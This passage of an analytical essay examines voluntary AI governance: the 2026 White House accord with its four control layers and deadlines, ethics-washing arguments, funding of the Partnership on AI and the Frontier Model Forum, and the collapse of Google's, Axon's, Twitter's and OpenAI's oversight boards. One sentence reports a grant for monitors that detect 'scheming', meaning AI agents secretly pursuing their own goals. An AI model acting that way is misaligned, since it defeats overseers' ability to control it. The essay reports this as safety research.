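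Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang gathered support for it, and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

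1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

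Public companies check their financial accounts in a similar way, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a committee of the board. But the law requires those audits and punishes false accounts. The accord contained no penalties, and it had no deadlines when the companies signed it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he also suggested about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), however, Trump was only considering such a board.

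Public promises can sometimes have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can treat a false statement to consumers as deception, and it has acted against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A specific promise, such as one to hire an auditor by a certain date, would be much easier to use in such a case than a promise of "robust internal controls".

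The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

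### What has happened since the accord

In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a government task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Another member is building a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. It is unclear whether the force is meant to replace the promised committee of about ten.

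The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting or inadequate fixes. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so the warning had no new penalty behind it. Companies may still take it seriously because the government can press them in other ways, including through its power as a customer.

The accord included no dates. These came on 3 December, after the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports them from the White House's statement.

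| What each company agreed to do | By when |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

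These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By February 2027, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is and whether its board committee has met. But the wording leaves room for delay. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting. The minimum standards are internal, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

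In the payoff example, an auditor makes a broken promise more likely to be discovered, but that affects the company's choice only if discovery leads to a loss. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers do not include publishing them. A determined board could act on a bad report, but customers and legislators might never learn of it.

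The accord now has dates, so it partly meets Wang and colleagues' recommendation on precision. It does less well on their recommendation to tailor commitments to companies, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, accepted the same four layers as OpenAI. It still falls furthest short on public verification.

### Is it ethics washing?

Critics of voluntary governance often go beyond saying that it fails and accuse companies of ethics washing. In 2019, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this accusation about guidelines he had helped a European Union expert group write. The group had discussed "red lines", uses of AI that it would rule out altogether, but its final text called them "critical concerns".

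The argument has six steps:

1. A company benefits from looking responsible, because customers, employees and legislators treat it better.
2. Founding an ethics body or signing a pledge makes a company look responsible whether or not its conduct changes.
3. Changing its conduct would cost more.
4. Outsiders can't tell which companies have changed.
5. Companies will therefore tend to buy the appearance without the change.
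6. Legislators who believe that the problem is in hand will postpone binding rules, so the public may end up worse off than if the body had never existed.

AI companies have a strong reason to look more careful. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But signing a pledge does not reliably improve a company's image, and it helps little if nobody finds the pledge convincing. Experts criticised the White House accord on the day it was signed.

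The third step fails for any practice that a company would have adopted anyway. The careful company in the payoff example is not ethics washing when it signs, but its signature doesn't make anyone safer. The fourth step is partly true. Wang and colleagues could tell from public documents which companies had evidence, but not which had changed. The sixth step, about delayed laws, can't be settled without evidence from legislatures.

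Motive is also difficult to prove. Executives may sign a pledge in good faith, and other managers may later refuse to fund it. To outsiders, this looks the same as a pledge signed in bad faith. Critics can therefore more easily support the claim that a scheme has not changed conduct than the claim that nobody ever intended it to.

Defenders reply that voluntary schemes produce information and norms, which measuring compliance at a single point in time misses. Wang and colleagues could score 16 companies against the same 30 indicators because the companies had signed a common list of promises. Of the eight companies in the study that make AI sound or images, six sit on the steering committee of a shared standard for labelling such content. A practice that starts as a promise can become a norm, so that a company has to explain why it doesn't follow it. It can also become law, and the White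 House accord says that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws and regulations". The legal scholar Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), warns against dismissing all ethical work in technology because companies have misused some of it.

The reply is right that a scheme with poor compliance can still be useful, but it assumes that the information reaches people who can act on it. Companies often control whether it does. Congress had required industrial plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, which allowed King and Lenox to show that members were falling behind. Wang and colleagues had only what the AI companies chose to publish.

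## Who pays for these bodies, and what does the money change?

AI companies pay for many of the bodies that guide or check them. A funder that loses interest in a voluntary body can stop paying without having to close it or criticise it in public. How soon this affects the body depends on the type of funding.

| Source of income | Who can stop it | How soon | Usual conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
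| Member fees | Each member | When its membership term ends, often after a year | Rights for the payer, such as a board seat |
| Company gifts | The company's managers | At the next yearly gift, or when a longer pledge runs out | Few formal ones, but often public credit |
| Foundation grants | The foundation's board and programme staff | When the grant ends, typically after one to three years | A stated purpose and progress reports |
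| Government project money | A minister or the legislature | At the next budget, sometimes sooner | Agreed deliverables, spending rules and audits |

Those who pay a fee usually get something in return. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, charges "anchor members" of its industry association $75,000 a year, which includes a seat on a steering committee. Its charitable arm charges no fees but expects members to contribute staff time or other resources.

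A company that makes a gift can't demand a particular report in return, and the body has no right to another gift. Foundation grants tend to last longer, but many pay for a specific project rather than running costs such as accounting. Government money changes with elections and budgets. The American AI testing centre, for example, depends on what Congress appropriates, and GPAI relied on its member governments. Unusually, Meta put the money for its Oversight Board into a trust so that the company couldn't easily take it back.

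### The Partnership on AI

Company gifts and foundation grants have funded the Partnership on AI for ten years. Apple joined the five founding companies early, and all six initially funded it with multi-year grants, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. The companies took six board seats, with Google and its subsidiary DeepMind sharing one, and recruited six directors from non-profit organisations. The bylaws still require equal numbers of directors from each group.

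A company needs the board's approval to join the Partnership, and each member company makes a yearly contribution. The Partnership treats its main company funding as general support, so a company can't fund one project and withhold money from another. Directors approve the overall research strategy but don't decide what a project concludes.

Membership grew quickly. By October 2018, the Partnership had more than 70 partners, including its first from China, the search company Baidu, as AI Business' *Baidu Becomes First Chinese Member Of Global AI Ethics Group* (2018) reported. By the end of 2024, it had 128 partners in 16 countries.

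Baidu left in June 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties*, quoting a Wired report, says Baidu cited the cost of membership and recent financial pressure. A company of Baidu's size could probably have afforded to stay, and US-China relations were worsening at the time. Baidu said it was discussing a renewal, but it is missing from the 2024 and 2025 partner lists.

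Access Now, an international digital rights group, resigned that October after about a year as a member. When it joined, it warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step towards binding safeguards. In its resignation letter, it gave two main reasons for leaving: civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking, and Access Now "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Members also disagreed so much that their joint publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted to ban some technologies, including facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. Its leaders concluded that the Partnership was unlikely to support such a ban, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020).

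The letter doesn't mention money, and its second reason would apply to any body that works by consensus. Some of the member companies had sold facial recognition software, so they and Access Now would have struggled to agree on a ban even if foundations had paid for everything. The first reason is more damaging, because the purpose of bringing companies together with groups like Access Now was to influence the companies.

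The two departures also affected the Partnership's finances differently. When Baidu left, the Partnership lost a yearly contribution. Access Now is a non-profit, and the Partnership's published rules require contributions only from companies, so its exit probably hurt the Partnership's credibility but not its income. A manager who has to disappoint either companies or non-profits therefore has a financial reason to keep the companies happy.

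### The turn to foundations and enterprise work

Foundations have supported the Partnership on AI for years, and an older funding page lists six of them, including the MacArthur, Ford and Knight foundations. But in 2024 philanthropy supplied only 14 per cent of the Partnership's revenue, while companies supplied 80 per cent, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Nearly all of the remaining 6 per cent was rent from property.

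The Partnership on AI set up a steering committee on AI and philanthropy that year. The Partnership's 2025 partner list includes seven grant-making foundations that were not on the previous list, and six of them had a representative on the committee. The Partnership reports that 53 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from companies and 47 per cent from philanthropy.

The companies probably gave less in 2025 than in 2024, though these percentages alone don't prove it. In 2024 they gave about $7.2 million. For the same amount to make up 53 per cent of revenue in 2025, total revenue would have had to reach $13.6 million, and the Partnership has never come close to that in any year with published accounts. An unusually large foundation grant could have raised revenue that high.

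On 12 May 2026, Humanity AI gave the Partnership a much smaller grant of $500,000. Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched Humanity AI in October 2025 as a five-year, $500 million programme. In announcing the grant, Partnership on AI (2026) linked it to AI's effects on workers' incomes, tools that help people recognise what is authentic, and early assessment of AI agents. At its 2024 rate of spending, the Partnership would use up $500,000 in about three weeks.

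A pooled fund can save an applicant from writing ten proposals, but the ten potential funders may then accept or reject the applicant together. If Humanity AI ends on schedule in 2030 and its members move on to other causes, the Partnership could lose several sources of income in the same year.

The Partnership has also involved companies beyond those that build the most advanced models. In 2025 it launched a committee on how businesses use AI, with a Salesforce executive among its members, and JPMorganChase appeared on the partner list. An executive at the bank Capital One had joined the board a year earlier. Companies that buy AI might want stricter guidance for developers than the developers would write for themselves, but they might equally want less guidance on how they treat their own staff and customers.

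The Partnership is doing well by the signs of survival described earlier. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* records 13 new partners, its first European steering committee, three reports on AI agents and a council of outside researchers to advise on the quality and independence of its work. By August 2026 the Partnership had also mapped the organisations that test and audit AI systems. Supporters of its framework on AI-generated media must publish case studies of how they apply it, and 18 organisations have done so. This requirement is modest, but many voluntary bodies demand less.

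Partnership on AI also raised company money through sponsorship of its tenth-anniversary dinner, the *Evening of Impact*, in New York on 26 October. It offered the main sponsor a leading speaking role, 20 seats near the stage and top billing for its brand. Sponsoring a dinner doesn't in itself give a company a say in research, but the company does get something in return, unlike companies that make the unrestricted gifts described in the Partnership's funding rules.

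### How long would the Partnership's reserves last?

American charities report their finances to the tax authority each year on Form 990. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the Partnership's filings from 2017 to 2024. The Partnership's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
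| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

The Partnership raised far more than it could spend in its first two years, when it was still hiring. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row, and its net assets fell by $7.3 million, more than half. Somebody looking at the accounts at the end of 2023 could have estimated how long the rest would last:

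$6.59 million ÷ $1.55 million a year ≈ 4.3 years

On that estimate, the reserves would have run out in the spring of 2028. At the average deficit of the previous five years, $1.46 million, they would have lasted 4.5 years.

Gifts instead rose by 43 per cent in 2024, from $5.9 million to $8.4 million, while spending rose by only 5 per cent. Net assets at the end of the year were about $7.2 million, $2.2 million more than the estimate implied. Companies supplied 80 per cent of revenue that year, so they paid for most of the recovery. The foundations' larger share came a year later.

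The five deficits may also look worse than they were. American accounting rules generally make a charity record a firm multi-year pledge as income in the year it is promised. Part of the surplus from 2017 and 2018 may therefore have been money the founders had promised for later years. If so, the Partnership was partly spending grants as planned. Reserves can also overstate how much a charity is free to spend, because they may include pledged money that hasn't arrived or money that a donor has restricted to one project.

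A body like this is in more danger from its funders leaving together, for example after a fall in technology shares, than from a steady deficit. If the companies had stopped paying at the end of 2024 and nothing else had changed, the Partnership would have had about $1.8 million a year from other sources and $8.4 million in costs. Its reserves would have lasted about 13 months. With the same total revenue but the 2025 split between companies and foundations, the reserves would have lasted about 21 months.

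Salaries made up nearly two-thirds of the Partnership's spending in 2024, so cutting costs would mean losing staff. It had 28 employees that year. Among treaty organisations, Debre and Dijkstra found lower death rates only in those with at least 50 staff.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum depends on far fewer funders than the Partnership. Amazon and Meta joined its four founding companies in 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and their representatives make up its entire board. The Partnership's charitable status requires it to serve the public, whereas the Forum has the tax status of an American trade association.

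The Forum's members commit to paying and taking part for at least three years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of its rules. Over that period, the Forum's income may be steadier than the Partnership's, which comes from yearly gifts. But if six members paid equal fees, the Forum would lose a sixth of its income when one left, while the Partnership could lose several of its smaller corporate partners without much trouble.

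The Forum publishes technical reports, short briefs and comments on public policy, although it says it doesn't lobby. It works on biological, nuclear and cyber risks, protecting models from theft, and companies' safety policies for their most advanced models. Its members also share information about risks through a programme it runs, but outsiders can't easily judge how useful that is.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build the most advanced models. The Forum's *Membership* also requires them to publicly acknowledge the risks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they must have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a launch.

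But that power belongs to the company. The Frontier Model Forum says its tasks are identifying good practice, supporting research and helping companies, governments and others share information. None of these tasks allows it to inspect a member's models or order a member to hold one back. Such an order would also be risky under competition law, because the members are rivals and an agreement to delay their products could look like a cartel.

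### How the AI Safety Fund lost its outside administrator

At first, the Forum's founders kept some distance from their money by letting somebody else spend it. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, to pay for independent research on the risks of advanced models. The donors included the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, a non-profit, as administrator, with a committee of outside experts to advise it. Meridian awarded the first grants in the spring of 2024.

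In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The Forum, whose board consists of AI companies' representatives, thus came to manage grants for research on those companies' models. Nobody seems to have planned this small case of absorption. The funders had protected the fund's independence through a contract with Meridian, and that protection ended when Meridian closed.

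The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* followed in December 2025. Eleven research groups, chosen from over 100 proposals, received more than $5 million in total. Apollo Research, for example, received a grant to build monitors that detect "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue goals of their own. SecureBio received one to test whether agents could carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Neither topic seems chosen to protect the companies from bad news.

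These grants are a poor test of the Forum's independence, though, because the fund had invited the proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. The next grants will be a better test. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. A narrow scope may be sensible for a fund that is running out of money, but it also gives whoever defines the scope more control over what researchers find out. The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but not the committee of outside experts, so it is unclear whether the committee still has a role.

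### Does industry money cause capture?

Critics argue that a body funded by AI companies will avoid offending them, even if no company threatens it. A director who needs next year's donation may choose a safer topic, or soften a sentence before any company has read it.

This is plausible, but a company's payment shows only that capture could happen. Drafts would be the most direct evidence. If an early version of a report criticised a funder's product and the final version dropped the criticism after the funder complained, that would come close to proof. Researchers could also check whether a body treats funders more gently than other companies that do the same thing, or whether its publications change after a large donor arrives or leaves.

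Nobody seems to have published evidence of this kind about the Partnership or the Forum. There is good evidence, though, that the Partnership depends on a few large donors. To remain a public charity, it has to calculate how much of its support is broadly based, and most donors' gifts count towards this only up to 2 per cent of its total support over five years, or about $700,000 per donor for 2020 to 2024. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows that $15.0 million of the $33.3 million it received in gifts was above this limit, so large donors supplied at least 45 per cent of the total. The Partnership still easily qualified, because 52 per cent of its support counted as public and it needed only a third.

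The companies also have a strong position on the board. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft chaired it from 2017 to 2023, and Jerremy Holland of Apple has since taken over. The board has equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, so neither group can outvote the other, but either can block a proposal if all its directors oppose it. The most likely result is guidance that neither side strongly dislikes. This fits what Access Now described, and it would happen even without company money.

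The Partnership's change of funders allows a rough before-and-after comparison. If company money was holding it back, its work should become tougher on developers as the foundations' share of revenue grows. Its publications in 2025 and 2026 are still mostly guidance, frameworks and recommendations, which is slight evidence against company money being the main restraint. But reports take a long time to write, and companies still supplied more than half of the revenue in 2025, so the comparison will be worth repeating in a few years.

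The term "capture" fits the Forum less well, because its founders never presented it as an independent check on themselves. They set it up to work on problems they share, and it seems to do that. The risk is that legislators treat its publications as independent advice.

Defenders of industry funding say that mixed sources and published accounts limit its influence. The argument for mixed sources is convincing if no single funder is essential and the funders want different things. The Partnership's move towards foundations helps with both. But foundations have their own agendas, and a grant with a stated purpose can steer research more directly than a company's unrestricted gift. Philanthropic funders can also have ties to the industry. Google's charitable arm had a seat on the Partnership's philanthropy committee, and Tallinn, who helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, was an early investor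 in Anthropic.

Published accounts help less than defenders suggest. They made it possible to calculate the Partnership's reserves above, and they would show a sudden collapse in income. But a charity can leave its donors' names off the public version of Form 990. The amounts of large gifts are generally public, so an outsider may learn that one donor provided a tenth of the budget without learning which company it was. An annual public list of funders and the amounts they gave would be much more useful for judging capture.

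Industry funders also differ in whether they can stop paying, which probably matters more than which industry they belong to. The argument tends to leave out this difference. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, their regulator, but a firm that dislikes a decision can't withhold its fees and keep trading with the public. A Forum member, by contrast, can leave when its commitment ends and keep releasing models.

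The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but the reports Stan summarises don't specify its enforcement powers. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic can stop paying the Authority after a bad audit, its finances will resemble the Forum's much more than FINRA's.

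## Why do companies' ethics and oversight boards break up?

A company that sets up its own ethics board controls the board's budget, appoints its members, decides what they see and can close it at any time. Google's external council, Axon's ethics board and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council could only advise their companies, and all three broke up between 2019 and 2022. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. It did so in November 2023, but most of the directors behind the decision left within days.

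### Google's council, 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Kent Walker, 2019) named eight outsiders who would discuss difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as the use of facial recognition. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a report summarising the discussions.

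Many employees objected to James, who had called transgender women "biological males", according to Business Insider. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned from the council within days because he didn't think it was the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published a letter calling for James's removal. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand people had signed by then, including academics and others from outside Google. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which keeps a copy, attributes the letter to 2,476 Google employees.

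The person who took credit for appointing James had defended the choice as "diversity of thought". In the letter, excerpted by Boing Boing (2019), the employees replied that Google was endorsing her views by giving her a say in its decisions.

Google closed the council, known as ATEAC, on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. In a note above the original announcement, the company wrote that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

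The "diversity of thought" defence has some merit, because a council that shared the staff's views on everything would have added little. But Google had chosen all eight members itself and gave no criteria in its announcement, so critics could treat each appointment as a statement of the company's values. The other members had no say in whether James stayed or the council continued without her.

### Axon's board, 2022

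Axon's board had a better start. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the fullest account of the break-up, board members credited it with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

In the spring of 2022, Axon asked its ethics board about a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would have used it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a responsible trial would need. They had begun writing a public report.

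On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a far larger plan than the one the board had considered. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live surveillance cameras and AI software that would activate them. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup (2023) that he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, a step its operating principles required.

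Nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that Axon had ignored years of warnings about constant real-time surveillance, and that the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. The board had 12 members, according to Fortune (2022), which fits the 8–4 vote, although Schuett and colleagues say it had 11. If all 12 voted, at least one member who had supported the small trial also resigned. This suggests the members left partly because Axon had bypassed them, not only because they disliked the drone. They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice earlier.

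Smith said that the only existing answer to a mass shooter was another person with a gun, and that society needed a better one. He believed the drone could save lives and that the public should discuss the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). His wish for public discussion doesn't explain why Axon couldn't consult its board first.

### Twitter's council, 2022

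Twitter founded its Trust and Safety Council in 2016. The council advised on harassment, child exploitation and suicide rather than on AI, but it depended on the company that created it, just as Google's and Axon's boards did. O'Brien and Ortutay (2022) reported in *Musk's Twitter dissolves its Trust and Safety Council* that it brought together about 100 outside organisations, whose representatives were volunteers and made no decisions about individual posts.

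After buying Twitter in late October 2022, Elon Musk said he would form a new council to help make major decisions about content, then changed his mind. *Twitter dissolves Trust and Safety Council* (Dang, 2022) reports that Twitter meanwhile laid off about half its workforce and its head of trust and safety resigned. Sixteen former members of the existing council wrote that Twitter hadn't consulted the full council since the takeover and had repeatedly rescheduled its meetings. Their account, *Joint Statement on the Disbanding of the Twitter Trust and Safety Council* (2022), was published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

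On Thursday 8 December Twitter confirmed a meeting for the following Monday and promised an "open conversation". Three council members resigned publicly the same day, saying that users' safety and wellbeing were declining. Musk amplified criticism of them and accused them of refusing for years to act on child exploitation. But the council only had an advisory group on that subject and no authority over how Twitter handled it. The former members soon faced online attacks.

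On Monday 12 December some of the remaining members emailed Twitter to demand that it stop misrepresenting their role. That evening, less than an hour before the meeting, Twitter dissolved the council by email.

Twitter said it was "reevaluating how best to bring external insights" and that the council was "not the best structure to do this". It would hold "bilateral or small group meetings" instead, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2022), a council member. Small meetings let a company choose whom to hear on each question and leave its advisers without a group that can object together, although a group of 100 organisations is unwieldy and some advisers may be franker in a small meeting. Twitter could have explained its new structure at the meeting it had just confirmed.

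### OpenAI's board, 2023

OpenAI began as a charity, and in 2023 its nonprofit board still governed the whole organisation, including the for-profit arm that sold ChatGPT. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at any mental task) benefits humanity. When OpenAI (2023) announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, it pointed out that most directors were independent of the company and that the independent directors held no shares in it.

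| Date in November 2023 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Friday 17 | The board votes 4–0 to dismiss Altman and removes Greg Brockman as its chairman. Mira Murati becomes interim chief executive. |
| Saturday 18 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has lawyers draw up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff. |
| Sunday 19 | The board replaces Murati with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. |
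| Monday 20 | By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees have signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. |
| Tuesday 21 | The board agrees to bring Altman back. |

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer, Altman and Taylor told staff.

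The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. More detail emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Sutskever had written a report for the other directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Frances Wang, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict didn't settle whose account was right.

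### What staff, investors and Microsoft could threaten

OpenAI's board could decide who ran the company but couldn't make employees stay. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported that employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. By the final count in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 97 per cent of the staff had signed the letter.

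When a whole workforce threatens to quit, the threat is often weak because each person would have to find another job and may suspect that colleagues will stay. Microsoft removed much of that risk by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone who followed them. Toner testified that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

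Employees also had a financial reason to want the crisis over. A group of investors was about to buy up to $1 billion of shares from employees and other holders, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. If employees had sold all of those shares, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt, as Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) reported. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the deal was back on track once he returned.

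OpenAI's investors could refuse to put in more money, and some, fearing heavy losses, asked lawyers whether they could sue the board (Tong, Hu and Godoy, *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*). *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that Altman's move to Microsoft might have made their shares worthless. A lawsuit might well have failed, since the directors' duty was to the mission, but defending it would have taken the directors' time and money.

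Microsoft was best placed to withstand OpenAI's collapse. It had committed $13 billion to the company, supplied its computing power and held a licence to its technology. If Microsoft had also hired most of the staff, it could have continued much of the work itself.

The board's only comparable threat was to let OpenAI fall apart, but that would have defeated the board's own purpose. The staff and technology would have moved to a company that the board did not control and that had no duty to OpenAI's mission. Any retention bonus the directors offered would have depended on money from the same investors and partner. Toner said that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how to pursue the mission. Sutskever voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

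Nadella gave a different account of Microsoft's part, denying that he had demanded Altman's return and saying he was trying to keep OpenAI stable while preparing for the worst. He complained that the directors wouldn't explain themselves clearly and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. But he acknowledged vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Taylor noted that the outgoing directors formally made the appointments.

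OpenAI's board may have failed mainly because it handled Altman's dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published its findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed, warned no important partners and held no full inquiry, and that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

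A fuller explanation on the first day might have kept some employees on the board's side. The directors gave almost no evidence, so staff had to choose between a leader they knew and a board most of them probably didn't. It's less clear that warning Microsoft would have helped, because the warning would have given Altman's supporters more time to organise. Even if the board had handled the dismissal well, staff could still have left and Microsoft could still have hired them.

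An oversight board can't count on a company's staff to support it. Employees helped to end Google's council because they thought the company was taking ethics too lightly, but OpenAI's employees opposed its board because they wanted their chief executive back.

OpenAI has since restructured, and its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has kept formal control. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, writes that a special class of share lets the Foundation choose the company's board even if it sells its 26 per cent stake. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card*. The special share protects the nonprofit from being outvoted by shareholders, but nobody outvoted the board in 2023, and the share can't stop employees from leaving. Stokel-Walker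 (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who could say no at Anthropic, where an independent trust appoints most of the directors.

### Four weaknesses

Google's council is the clearest example of what can go wrong when a company picks the members. The immediate danger is that the company will pick people who agree with it, but Google's choices caused a different problem. Outsiders judged the council by its most controversial member before it had given any advice. OpenAI's directors were supposed to choose their own successors, but during the crisis the company's largest investor helped decide who was acceptable.

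A board also sees only what the company shows it, and OpenAI's board is the best example. Toner testified that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley said that the nonprofit structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors generally have a legal right to see company records, but they have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's new board set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which should let some information reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. Axon's board had a milder version of the problem. The company showed it a small trial and then announced a much larger plan.

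A company can ignore its board's advice, as Axon did. Companies have a reasonable case for making the final decision, because they are legally responsible for their products and their advisers usually aren't. The members who resigned from Axon's board accepted that their role was "advisory only". Twitter went further and stopped asking its full council for advice. Meta's Oversight Board avoids this weakness when it rules on individual posts, because those rulings are binding.

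Members of an advisory board can punish a company only by resigning, and each of them can do it only once. The threat of resignation may make the company more careful, but members who resign lose their access, and the company can replace them with people who are easier to work with. Axon's board is the clearest example. At Twitter, three members were attacked for resigning, and the policy did not change. OpenAI's board had a much stronger sanction, but it also worked only once, because three of the four directors who used it lost their seats.

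### Can a public resignation work?

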